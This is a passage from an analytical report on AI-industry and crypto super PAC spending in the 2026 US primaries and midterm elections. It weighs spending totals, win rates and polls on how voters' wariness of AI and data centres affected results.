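Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, drew the opposite conclusion. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against the attacks "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, also said that Bores had not been well known before he became a target. Press coverage made him a national figure, and WYSU judged that the advertising had mainly raised his profile.

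The available polls give this account only limited support.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conway's campaign, early March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Leading the Future, March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Public First Action, March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Emerson College, May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| AARP, June, voters aged 50 and over | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% |
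| **Result, 23 June** | **35%** | **39%** | **11%** | **6%** |

Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* published the two networks' polls, which disagreed, each suggesting that its sponsor's advertisements were working. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) came from a campaign with its own interest in the results but no reason to favour either network. It put Bores at 11 per cent, as Leading the Future's poll had. By then the attacks had been running for about three months. If Bores started in single digits, as Calvin says, the attacks had not yet raised his support by much. With 500 respondents, the margin of error on 11 per cent is nearly 3 points, so his support may not have risen at all.

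Bores gained 24 points between GQR's poll and the election, but Lasher gained 28 without any publicity from AI groups. In March, a plurality of voters were undecided, and as the race narrowed to two candidates, most of them had to go to Bores or Lasher. Schlossberg and Conway also lost supporters. In Emerson College Polling's May survey, Bores and Lasher were almost level. Much of Bores's rise could therefore have come from the narrowing of the field, and the rest from attacks, supportive advertising, his own campaign or some mixture of these.

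To separate the effects of the attacks from those of the supportive advertising, we would need two polls that asked whether people had heard of Bores and what they thought of him, one from before November 2025 and the other from mid-February. Between those dates, Leading the Future was attacking him and its rival had not yet started spending, whereas every later poll reflects the effects of both.

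### Or would Lasher have won anyway?

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and much of the political establishment on Manhattan's West Side, his home ground, backed him, while Bores represented part of the East Side. In the June survey by AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, Lasher led by 11 points among voters aged 50 and over, who tend to turn out in primaries. Prediction markets, where people bet on election results, already had him well ahead in March, before 90 per cent of the AI money had arrived.

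Voters also couldn't easily choose between the two front-runners on AI, because both had supported the same law. The New Yorker talked to people in the district a week before the vote and found them just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel, opposing Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party, Nguyen writes.

This is the most convincing explanation of the three, though Bores came closer than the markets would have suggested in March. The advertising could still have had some effect under this explanation, as long as the combined effect of the $8 million against him and the $19 million for him was too small to change the winner. A detailed map of the results could strengthen the explanation if it showed that Lasher won the West Side and Bores the East Side by about the margins their earlier elections would predict, which would leave little for the AI money to explain. A survey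 asking people why they voted as they did would also help, although voters are not always good judges of what influenced them.

Neither network got the result it paid for. Leading the Future helped defeat one sponsor of the RAISE Act, but another sponsor won. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the Public First Action network wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". The winner does support regulation, but did not owe the win to the network.

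### Two races in Utah

On the same day as the New York primary, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, won his race for the Utah state Senate after criticising AI super PACs and what Axios called tech oligarch money. Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed him to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more open about their products. He refused, and after winning he said he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate.

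Fiefia's victory is the clearest case in the primaries of a candidate campaigning against AI money and winning, and he did it in a Republican state against the wishes of a Republican president. It shows that a Republican could campaign this way and still win, but not that the message won votes. A state legislative race in Utah is also very different from one in which a network spends $8 million on attacks.

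Another Utah result points the other way. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, challenged Congressman Blake Moore and made a central issue of his position on Stratos, a huge proposed data centre. Moore didn't oppose the project. He said that data centres mattered for national security and that local communities should have a say in how the centres used water. Moore won, so Utah voters' anger about data centres was not enough to unseat an incumbent who had responded to it cautiously.

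### Crypto's better record

Outside Illinois, crypto did much better. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs over the whole season, and $30.8 million (64 per cent) went to the winning side, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The winners included Barry Moore and Andy Barr, Republican candidates for the Senate in Alabama and Kentucky, and three Democratic candidates for the House: Christian Menefee in Texas, Adrian Boafo in Maryland and Jasmine Clark in Georgia. Apart from Stratton and Ford, the main failure was in Florida, where the industry spent $2.1 million against the Democrat Oliver Gilbert.

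Without the $10.3 million spent against Stratton, about 81 per cent of the money in competitive primaries would have gone to winners. The record is more meaningful than Leading the Future's because White left out candidates who were already likely to win, on whom the industry spent tens of millions more.

Doing better than chance still doesn't prove that the money worked, because a group that studies the polls before it spends can do that without changing any votes. White wrote that it was unclear after the primaries whether the defeats were early signs of a backlash against technology money or the industry had simply attacked strong candidates. The second explanation fits Stratton's race in Illinois well. Any backlash against crypto was selective, since Democratic primary voters in Texas, Maryland and Georgia chose candidates with crypto support in the same season.

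### $50.7 million, and no clean test

Sledge found in federal records that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that 42 per cent of it went on Bores. According to CNBC, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by early July. Of these, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their primaries. The candidate who lost was Jackson. The Public First Action network had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

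On these numbers, candidates backed by AI money rarely lost their primaries. Rogelberg nevertheless concluded that AI companies were getting "very little in return". Both descriptions are fair, because the groups usually backed incumbents, as Kovacevich pointed out, and incumbents usually win. A long list of such wins can impress other politicians, but it is weak evidence that the money changed any results. Where the two networks spent the most, one backed a losing candidate and the other got a winner it didn't want.

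The primaries ruled out a strong version of the backlash, in which an AI group's support is enough to make a candidate lose, because 25 of Leading the Future's 26 candidates won. That record is compatible with a weaker version, in which the support loses a candidate some votes among people who know about it. Most voters didn't know, and a safe candidate could lose a few points and still win easily. In July, Axios found that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing" on AI alone.

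A test of the weaker version would need voters who knew who was behind the advertising and had a real choice between candidates who disagreed on AI. Voters in most of the country didn't know who was behind it. Manhattan voters had plenty of information, but both leading candidates favoured regulation, and Leading the Future supported neither of them. The candidate with the most AI money behind him had written an AI safety law. The voters were also Democrats in the country's richest district, and a general election would involve a much wider public.

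## How did the candidates they backed fare in November?

Most of the candidates backed by AI and crypto money in the close races of 3 November lost. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported that Republicans had lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts by the next morning. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Crypto groups had put most of their general-election money into the Ohio Senate race, and the AI groups had largely kept out of close contests.

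### The AI groups pull back

Five days before the vote, Sledge calculated from federal records and independent race ratings that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although it had plenty of money left.

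Sledge's explanation is that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group that tracks campaign money, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Other reasons are possible. Leading the Future had preferred likely winners since the first primaries. A group that needs votes from both parties also takes a risk when it spends in a race that could decide control of Congress, because the party it opposed may hold that against it later.

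The network spent a little more in the final week. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's estimate that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, including primaries, according to figures Stan took from White's tracker. Crypto groups spent about $170 million, so the $250 million figure in many headlines combines both industries' spending.

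*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a lower AI total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want lighter rules and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter ones. That split is doubtful because White's tracker later put spending by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, at $37.6 million. That is about $10 million more than Gage gives for all the groups on that side, and a super PAC has little reason to spend that much after an election. The two camps may well have spent about the same.

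White's figures also allow a rough check on Sledge's 5 per cent. On election night, White counted $112 million of AI and crypto money in the general election in *Election results*, including $92.4 million in 16 races that forecasters had rated as tossups or leaning. White later attributed about $94 million of the first sum and $83 million of the second to crypto groups. That leaves about $18 million and $9 million for the AI groups, which means roughly 12 per cent of their $79 million went to close general-election races. This estimate is still small, but it is probably higher than Sledge's because it covers the last week and more of the smaller groups.

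### Twelve close races

By the morning of 4 November, news organisations had called 12 of the competitive races in which the two industries had spent money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the amounts spent, some of them during the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | None listed | $64 million for Jon Husted (R) and against Sherrod Brown (D) | Brown |
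| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn (independent), $350,000 for Ricketts | Ricketts |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | $810,000 for Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Texas Senate | None listed | $1.4 million for Ken Paxton (R) and against James Talarico (D) | Talarico |
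| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | $700,000 for Hinson | Josh Turek (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | None listed | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | None listed | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Wisconsin 1st | None listed | $1.9 million for Bryan Steil (R) and against Mitchell Berman (D) | Berman |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | $200,000 for Marques and against Shomari Figures (D) | Figures |
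| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | None listed | Rutinel |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | None listed | Don Davis (D) |

White counted nine of the 12 as defeats for the industries, Nebraska and Colorado as wins, and North Carolina as mixed because AI groups had spent on both sides there.

### South Carolina and Leading the Future's other losses

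The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race. Leading the Future's committees supported Senator Darline Graham through a primary run-off and then in the general election, which she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thought the industry spent so much on Graham because it was desperate to keep its allies in Congress, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI.

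Published figures for the AI money supporting Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Rouhandeh reported $4.5 million on 30 October, and White reported nearly $4.1 million on 4 November. A day later, Stan reported $4.8 million, counting two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Gage contrasts Stan's figure with the $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker of FEC records.

Late advertising can't explain the whole range, because White's total is lower than the one Rouhandeh published five days earlier. More likely, the counts handle the filings differently. A late advertisement appears in both a 24-hour report and the next regular one, so anyone adding up the money has to remove duplicates. They must also decide whether to include the run-off and which committees belong to the industry. The higher figure may include spending that White and Transformer missed, or it may count some spending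 twice.

Leading the Future's candidate also lost in Montana's 1st district, where its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint. The race was too close to call on 4 November, but his defeat was clear within two days. In North Carolina's 1st, Laurie Buckhout won her March primary with the network's help but lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. However, White dates the $509,000 for Buckhout to her primary, which would make the record zero wins in two races. The network also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won Florida's 25th district. Gage mentions his win separately from those in safe seats, so under a looser definition of "competitive" the record becomes one win in four races.

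Alliance for a Better Future, a second group that supported AI development, spent about $2 million in the Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas. All four of its candidates lost, including Susan Collins, who had represented Maine in the Senate for decades. In Kansas, the group's advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

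Most of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed ran for safe seats. In California, technology-funded super PACs also generally succeeded by supporting Democrats in safe districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*. In a safe New York district, AI and crypto super PACs spent $2.8 million supporting the Democrat Ritchie Torres, all but about $5,000 of it on his primary, White's tracker shows.

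### Colorado and the groups that wanted stricter rules

Groups favoring stricter AI rules had their clearest success in Colorado's 8th district, where Manny Rutinel unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. The Public First Action network spent $600,000 against Evans. Chris Larsen's committee, You Can Push Back, had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. Larsen made his fortune in crypto, but the committee works mainly on AI regulation, so its spending counts as AI money.

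Elsewhere, the network's results split almost exactly by party. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, all of whom won: Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans on the list, only Pete Ricketts in Nebraska won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer, both from Texas, won their primaries with the network's support but lost in November. Rhett Marques lost in Alabama even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans.

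The two AI camps backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th. Leading the Future, the network that wanted lighter rules, supported Moskowitz, the Democrat, and the Public First Action network supported Scott Singer, the Republican. Here too, the Democrat won. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans with support from either camp lost.

Two smaller groups concentrated on defeating the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance began the summer with less than $400,000 but spent $612,000 against Buckhout. Tomorrow Together, led by two Democratic strategists, supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres. The candidates it favoured won all six races it spent in, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

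Gage credits the pair with 11 wins out of 11, because all five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost too. But both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the total covers only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national result. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, whose race had been too close to call on 4 November. Another of the group's targets, Jay Feely, lost Arizona's 1st district after a similarly slow count.

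### Crypto loses Ohio and wins Nebraska

Crypto money helped unseat Sherrod Brown in 2024, but he returned to the Senate by winning the special election for JD Vance's old seat. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million opposing him and supporting his opponent, Husted. White calls this the most the industry has ever spent on one race, and nearly five times what it spent on any other in 2026.

White reports that Fairshake spent $58.6 million on the three competitive general-election races it lost (Ohio, Wisconsin's 1st and Michigan's 4th), so at least $5 million of the Ohio money must have come from other crypto groups. Republican Bill Huizenga lost the Michigan race, the last of the four that had been too close to call on 4 November.

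The defeat in Wisconsin cost much less, but it removed a valuable ally, Bryan Steil. He chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, which handles crypto legislation.

Fairshake's only win in a competitive general-election race was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent. Osborn had spoken positively about crypto, but Ricketts, the Republican incumbent, sat on the Senate Banking Committee, and White thinks this is probably why the industry favoured him. Ricketts won an unexpectedly hard race. The money may have helped, since the contest was close and the spending large, but a Republican incumbent in Nebraska would normally expect to win without it.

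### How to win 92 per cent of the time

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, or 92 per cent. White's count was slightly different and divided the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

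Together, those make an overall success rate close to Fairshake's own:

(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 = 91 per cent

Fairshake's candidates won 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 per cent. A person guessing 18 coin tosses would get at least ten right about 41 per cent of the time. The overall win rate was high because four-fifths of the races had an obvious favourite. It would still have been 80 per cent if Fairshake's candidates had lost every competitive race.

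Any group with enough money can raise its win rate in the same way. If it wins 10 of 18 close races and then supports 62 candidates who are sure to win, it has won 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent. Such candidates are also cheap to support. In the general election, crypto groups spent $10.4 million on favourites in 31 races, an average of about $335,000 each. The Ohio money would have paid for about 190 more races at that average.

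Spending on favourites can still reward members of Congress who have helped the industry, and White thinks that is one of its purposes. The wins also make good publicity. After the 2024 election, Fairshake cited a similar figure, 91 per cent, as proof that voters' wishes were "clear".

White counts one fewer race overall than Fairshake and one more defeat. They may have treated a late result differently, or a candidate who won a primary and then lost the general election. White found four races in which crypto groups spent money in the primary supporting a candidate who won it but lost in November. In his breakdown, White counts that money as successful in the primary. If Fairshake backed all four candidates, counting them as defeats would lower its overall success rate from 91 to 87 per cent.

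Fairshake won one of its four competitive general-election races. If White's 18 competitive races include those four, it won nine of the other 14 (64 per cent), which were primaries and run-offs. Most of its wins in competitive races came before November, so a single rate for the whole year would be misleading.

### Counting dollars instead of races

A success rate gives the $81,000 spent in Kansas the same weight as the $64 million spent in Ohio. Counting dollars avoids this. In White's early count for the 12 races, $28.3 million of AI and crypto money, or 27 per cent, was on the winning side and $74.7 million was on the losing side.

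That result reverses if the Ohio race is excluded. Without its $64 million, spending on losing candidates falls to $10.7 million, and 73 per cent of the remaining money went to winners.

The combined totals also hide large differences between the industries and between the two AI camps. The sums in White's list for the individual races divide as follows:

| Source of the money | On the winning side | On the losing side |
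|---|---|---|
| Crypto groups | $13.9 million | $69.0 million |
| AI groups for lighter rules | None | $6.7 million |
| AI groups for stricter rules | $2.5 million | $1.0 million |

These sums come to about $77 million on the losing side, close to White's total, but only about $16 million on the winning side. White's winning total of $28.3 million must include about $12 million that the list doesn't itemise, so the improvement without Ohio may be smaller than it appears from White's totals. Of the itemised money outside Ohio, 56 per cent went to winners.

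Even that depends on one race, because nearly all of the crypto money on the winning side was spent in Nebraska. White's updated figures for crypto alone, which include Michigan's 4th, show $69.5 million spent on the losing side in seven competitive general-election races and $13.5 million on the winning side in one. Without Ohio, 71 per cent of the money went to a winner, but the industry still lost six of the seven remaining races.

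The AI groups' sums are small enough that a single candidate can greatly affect the totals. Graham accounts for about three-fifths of the losses on the lighter-rules side, and Marques accounts for all the losses on the stricter-rules side. Neither side's record in these races is large enough to show how effective its spending is.

Fairshake's primary results make its record over the whole election cycle look less disastrous. Still, by White's count, about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to supporting losing candidates or opposing winning ones, which is far from a 92 per cent success rate.

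### What the groups made of the results

The Public First Action network called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", in a statement that Stan quotes. That fairly describes how Leading the Future's candidates did in close races, but it leaves out that most of the network's own Republicans also lost and that people in the AI industry had given the network money. Brad Carson, who leads the network's Democratic super PAC, said, "We showed our might." The Colorado result gives his claim some support, but one incumbent's defeat in a Democratic landslide is weak evidence of the network's influence.

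According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". The opponents of the candidates it backed lost, but so did many Republicans whom no AI group had supported.

White notes that Fairshake relied on its 92 per cent figure and said little about Ohio. After the 2024 election, it had claimed credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately. White argues that much of the industry's influence in Congress rests on fear of its money, and that Brown's return has given lawmakers less reason to be afraid. Fairshake can answer that it still has tens of millions of dollars, and that few politicians would want to face even an unsuccessful $64 million campaign.

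Leading the Future did not present the election as a success. It said it was committed to an effort lasting several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

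## Did wariness of AI change how people voted?

Opposition to data centres probably won Democrats some votes in November. There is much less evidence that AI money lost candidates votes, mainly because most voters didn't know which candidates it supported. The election results alone aren't enough to measure either effect, because Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in races where AI groups had spent little or nothing.

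### Four steps to a lost vote

A candidate loses the vote of someone who distrusts the AI industry only if that voter learns that the industry paid for advertising on the candidate's behalf, holds it against the candidate, and cares enough to vote for someone else or stay home. Voters can fail to meet any of these conditions, so widespread distrust may lead to very few lost votes.

Suppose 250,000 people vote in a House race, and half of them would normally choose the candidate with AI backing. Of those 125,000 supporters, 60 per cent dislike the industry. A tenth of that group learn about the advertising, half of those blame the candidate, and a tenth of those switch to the opponent. Those 375 switched votes change the margin by 750 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

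These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which steps matter most. Even if every supporter disliked the industry, the change would be only 0.5 points. If the opponent's advertising told 60 per cent of the people who disliked the industry about the connection, the change would be 1.8 points, enough to decide a close race.

### Many voters were wary, but few knew about the money

A large majority of voters in the closest contests thought AI needed rules. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports two surveys from early 2026, one of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and one of 3,969 in eight states. In both, 81 per cent preferred guardrails on AI, while 8 per cent in the districts and 6 per cent in the states preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns for regulation, and "guardrails" is vague, but the gap is too wide for wording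 alone to explain. In the eight states, 55 per cent were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its potential growth, and 19 per cent were more excited.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58 per cent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Despite the article's title, these answers don't show whether anyone voted differently because of AI.

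Many people chose a neutral answer when a poll offered one. In a New York Times/Siena poll in May, 45 per cent of registered voters said AI was neither mostly good nor mostly bad, while 35 per cent said it was mostly bad and 16 per cent mostly good, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

Far fewer people knew about the AI industry's political spending. Only 9 per cent of Politico's respondents had heard of Leading the Future in April, and the super PACs did little afterwards to make themselves known. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, wrote on election day that the two main AI networks' advertisements had "largely avoided" AI. The Campaign Legal Center notes that some AI donors also gave through groups that don't disclose their donors.

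Some groups and candidates, however, did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants AI money to become a liability for candidates, ran ads in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI. Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. In Michigan's Senate race, Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, tied it to jobs and prices, and proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal agency to regulate AI. Curi saw such races as an early test of whether a candidate could win by campaigning openly on AI. El-Sayed won, but so did Democrats who said much less about it.

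In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates of both parties hurrying to distance themselves from data-centre projects. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in September that neither party was willing to use the public's mistrust of AI labs. Both reports can be right, because a politician can oppose a particular data centre without taking on OpenAI or explaining what Congress should do about its models.

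### "Data Center Darline"

The defeat of Senator Darline Graham, whom Leading the Future supported in South Carolina, doesn't establish that AI money became a liability, though it looks like the best example. Annie Andrews's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline", but according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), they also presented her as a puppet of Trump who cared more about promoting the president's data centre than about reducing the cost of living. The result doesn't show whether voters turned against Graham over Trump, prices or data centres. Voters could also dislike her position on data centres, which the nickname attacked, without having heard of Leading the Future.

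A similar attack in Ohio targeted the candidate's record rather than AI money. Axios reports that Sherrod Brown spent millions over the summer on advertisements calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers", because Husted had courted the industry for years as lieutenant governor. White's list of spending in the race includes no money from AI groups supporting Husted. Curi notes that Husted did benefit from spending by Elon Musk's super PAC, and Musk's businesses include an AI developer, so Brown could have attacked him over AI money.

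Several Democrats running for governor took a similar position. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats who were tough on data centres ended long periods of Republican control. All three states have many data centres.

But the issue didn't always divide the candidates clearly. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Mamo took their shifts as signs of public pressure but had not seen either campaign's private polling. That polling would show whether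 the candidates were responding to voters who might switch or only to loud local protests.

In Utah, Blake Moore won his June primary against a challenger who had made a data centre a campaign issue. Axios concluded from that month's results that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". The November results support that modest claim. Candidates could attack data centres and win, but that doesn't mean they won because of the attacks.

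### Would voters punish a candidate for taking AI money?

The most striking evidence that wariness of AI would change votes is the survey in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, published in October. Three-quarters of likely voters said AI super PAC money would put them off a candidate, and a quarter of respondents said they would cross party lines for a candidate who firmly opposed AI companies and new data centres. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, attributes the survey to Guardrails Action, an advocacy group connected to Guardrails Alliance, and gives the sample as more than 3,000. Landymore describes the super PAC question as being about candidates who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC.

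Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby. Common Dreams used the comparison with AIPAC in the headline of its article, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

If the survey did ask about a donation to a candidate, respondents were judging something super PACs cannot legally make. Voters who would blame a candidate for accepting a donation might be more forgiving of advertisements the candidate didn't request.

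Questions of this kind also let people express disapproval of a candidate they know nothing else about, without giving anything up. Surveys on AIPAC show the same pattern. In April, 64 per cent of 515 likely Democratic primary voters in Michigan said they would be less likely to support a Senate candidate who received donations from AIPAC and other pro-Israel groups, while 10 per cent said more likely, according to Drop Site News' *Voters Think Candidates Who Won’t Stand Up To AIPAC Won’t Fight*. But when a survey for J Street, a liberal group critical of AIPAC, asked Jewish Democrats how an AIPAC endorsement would affect their vote, 47 per cent said it wouldn't matter and 40 per cent said "less likely", according to the Washington Times (2026). Some of the gap may reflect different views on Israel among Jewish Democrats and Michigan primary voters, rather than the wording, but a large group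 evidently regards an endorsement as irrelevant when given the option to say so.

The claim that a quarter would change parties is hard to take literally. If a quarter of the Republican's supporters in an evenly divided state moved to a Democrat who opposed AI companies, the Democrat would win by 25 points. Many respondents probably wanted to show how strongly they felt, or already preferred the party they said they would switch to.

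Blaettler's comparison between industries is more believable than either percentage, because if respondents exaggerated their reactions to every kind of money, the exaggeration would largely cancel out in a ranking. AI money may well have been less popular than crypto money in those three states, even if neither would have changed many votes.

The Institute for Family Studies provides better evidence of conditional opposition among Republicans than this survey does, because the institute is a conservative research group. Its *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, concentrated in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, also from the institute, reports that Trump voters in the Republican-leaning states were less likely to support a candidate who favoured federal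 preemption of state AI laws, and more likely to support one who would protect children from AI. These are still predictions about a single issue, which the same voters had to weigh in November against everything else they knew about the candidates, including their parties.

A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. A polling firm could show every respondent the same two candidates, with their parties and positions on several issues, and tell a random half that an AI super PAC had advertised for one of them. Any difference in that candidate's support between the halves, beyond chance, would be the effect of knowing about the money. The pollster could tell a third group that the advertising came from a trade union's or an oil company's super PAC, to check whether people object to AI money in particular or to outside money in general.

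Politico's matchup, in which the candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules did badly, had no such control group. The published results of the Guardrails Action survey don't include one either, although its sample was large enough. If the sample had been split into two groups of 1,500 people, the margin of error for the difference between them would have been at most 3.6 points before weighting. That would have been enough to detect an effect of four points, and a much smaller effect would have meant that candidates had little to fear from the backing itself.

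### Why one poll says 1 per cent and another 56

Surveys on how much AI mattered to voters produced wildly different results.

| Survey | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June | The importance of 39 issues | 29th, but with the largest rise |

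Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, presented the 1 per cent result at a Newsweek discussion a week after the election. Gage cites the NBC figure. Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. A voter who was angry about prices, corruption, health care and data centres could call all four major factors, but might not choose data centres if asked which one mattered most.

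*It was a data center election after all*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the vote, said that a majority had told exit pollsters data centres were "a top issue". If this refers to the NBC result, it overstates the finding, since a voter can name many major factors but usually has only a few top issues. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56 per cent would include anyone who cared about a proposed data centre nearby but had no opinion on AI.

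Voters can call something a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. A lifelong Democrat who opposes data centres, for example, would have voted for Brown even without that issue. To find out whose votes changed, a pollster would have to interview the same voters several times before and after the campaign, or at least report the answers of those who switched parties separately.

Cygnal's figure might also understate AI's importance because voters could have described their worries about it in other terms. People who worried that a data centre would raise their electricity bills could have given the cost of living as their reason for voting, and people who feared losing their jobs to AI could have named the economy. Mamo said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was moving too fast for them to control. Blue Rose Research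 (2026) also connects AI to concerns about money. It found that only one in four Americans felt confident about their financial future, and concluded that people wanted government to protect them in an economy that already felt rigged.

These wider concerns were among voters' top priorities. In August, Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026) asked 2,400 likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas to choose up to five priorities for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living came first (48 per cent), followed by government corruption (47), jobs and the economy (36), health care (34), and government spending and debt (32). Candidates who tied data centres to electricity bills, or AI super PACs to corruption, were appealing to concerns that voters already had.

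Rogelberg reported the Blue Rose ranking, based on more than 6,000 respondents, in the week of New York's primary. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said at the time that he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters". AI may have ranked higher by November, since it was already rising faster than the other issues and the data-centre campaign had barely begun. But even a large rise from 29th place could have left it well behind prices.

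Even a low-ranked issue can hurt a candidate in a close race. In a race with 250,000 voters, 1 per cent is 2,500 people, and if all of them switched sides, the gap between the candidates would move by 5,000 votes, or two points. The actual effect of Cygnal's 1 per cent would be smaller, because some of them presumably already supported the candidate they voted for, and a few may have wanted more AI.

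Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people wanted politicians to be tough on AI but had chosen their candidates for other reasons.

### Which party gained from the issue

An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that paid for the poll, wants politicians to see data centres as a winning issue. Voters who have just chosen a Democrat are also likely to say that Democrats are better on most things. The 21-point figure would be more informative if compared with the party's lead on subjects that played little part in the campaign. If Democrats led by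 15 points on those too, little of the advantage would be specific to data centres.

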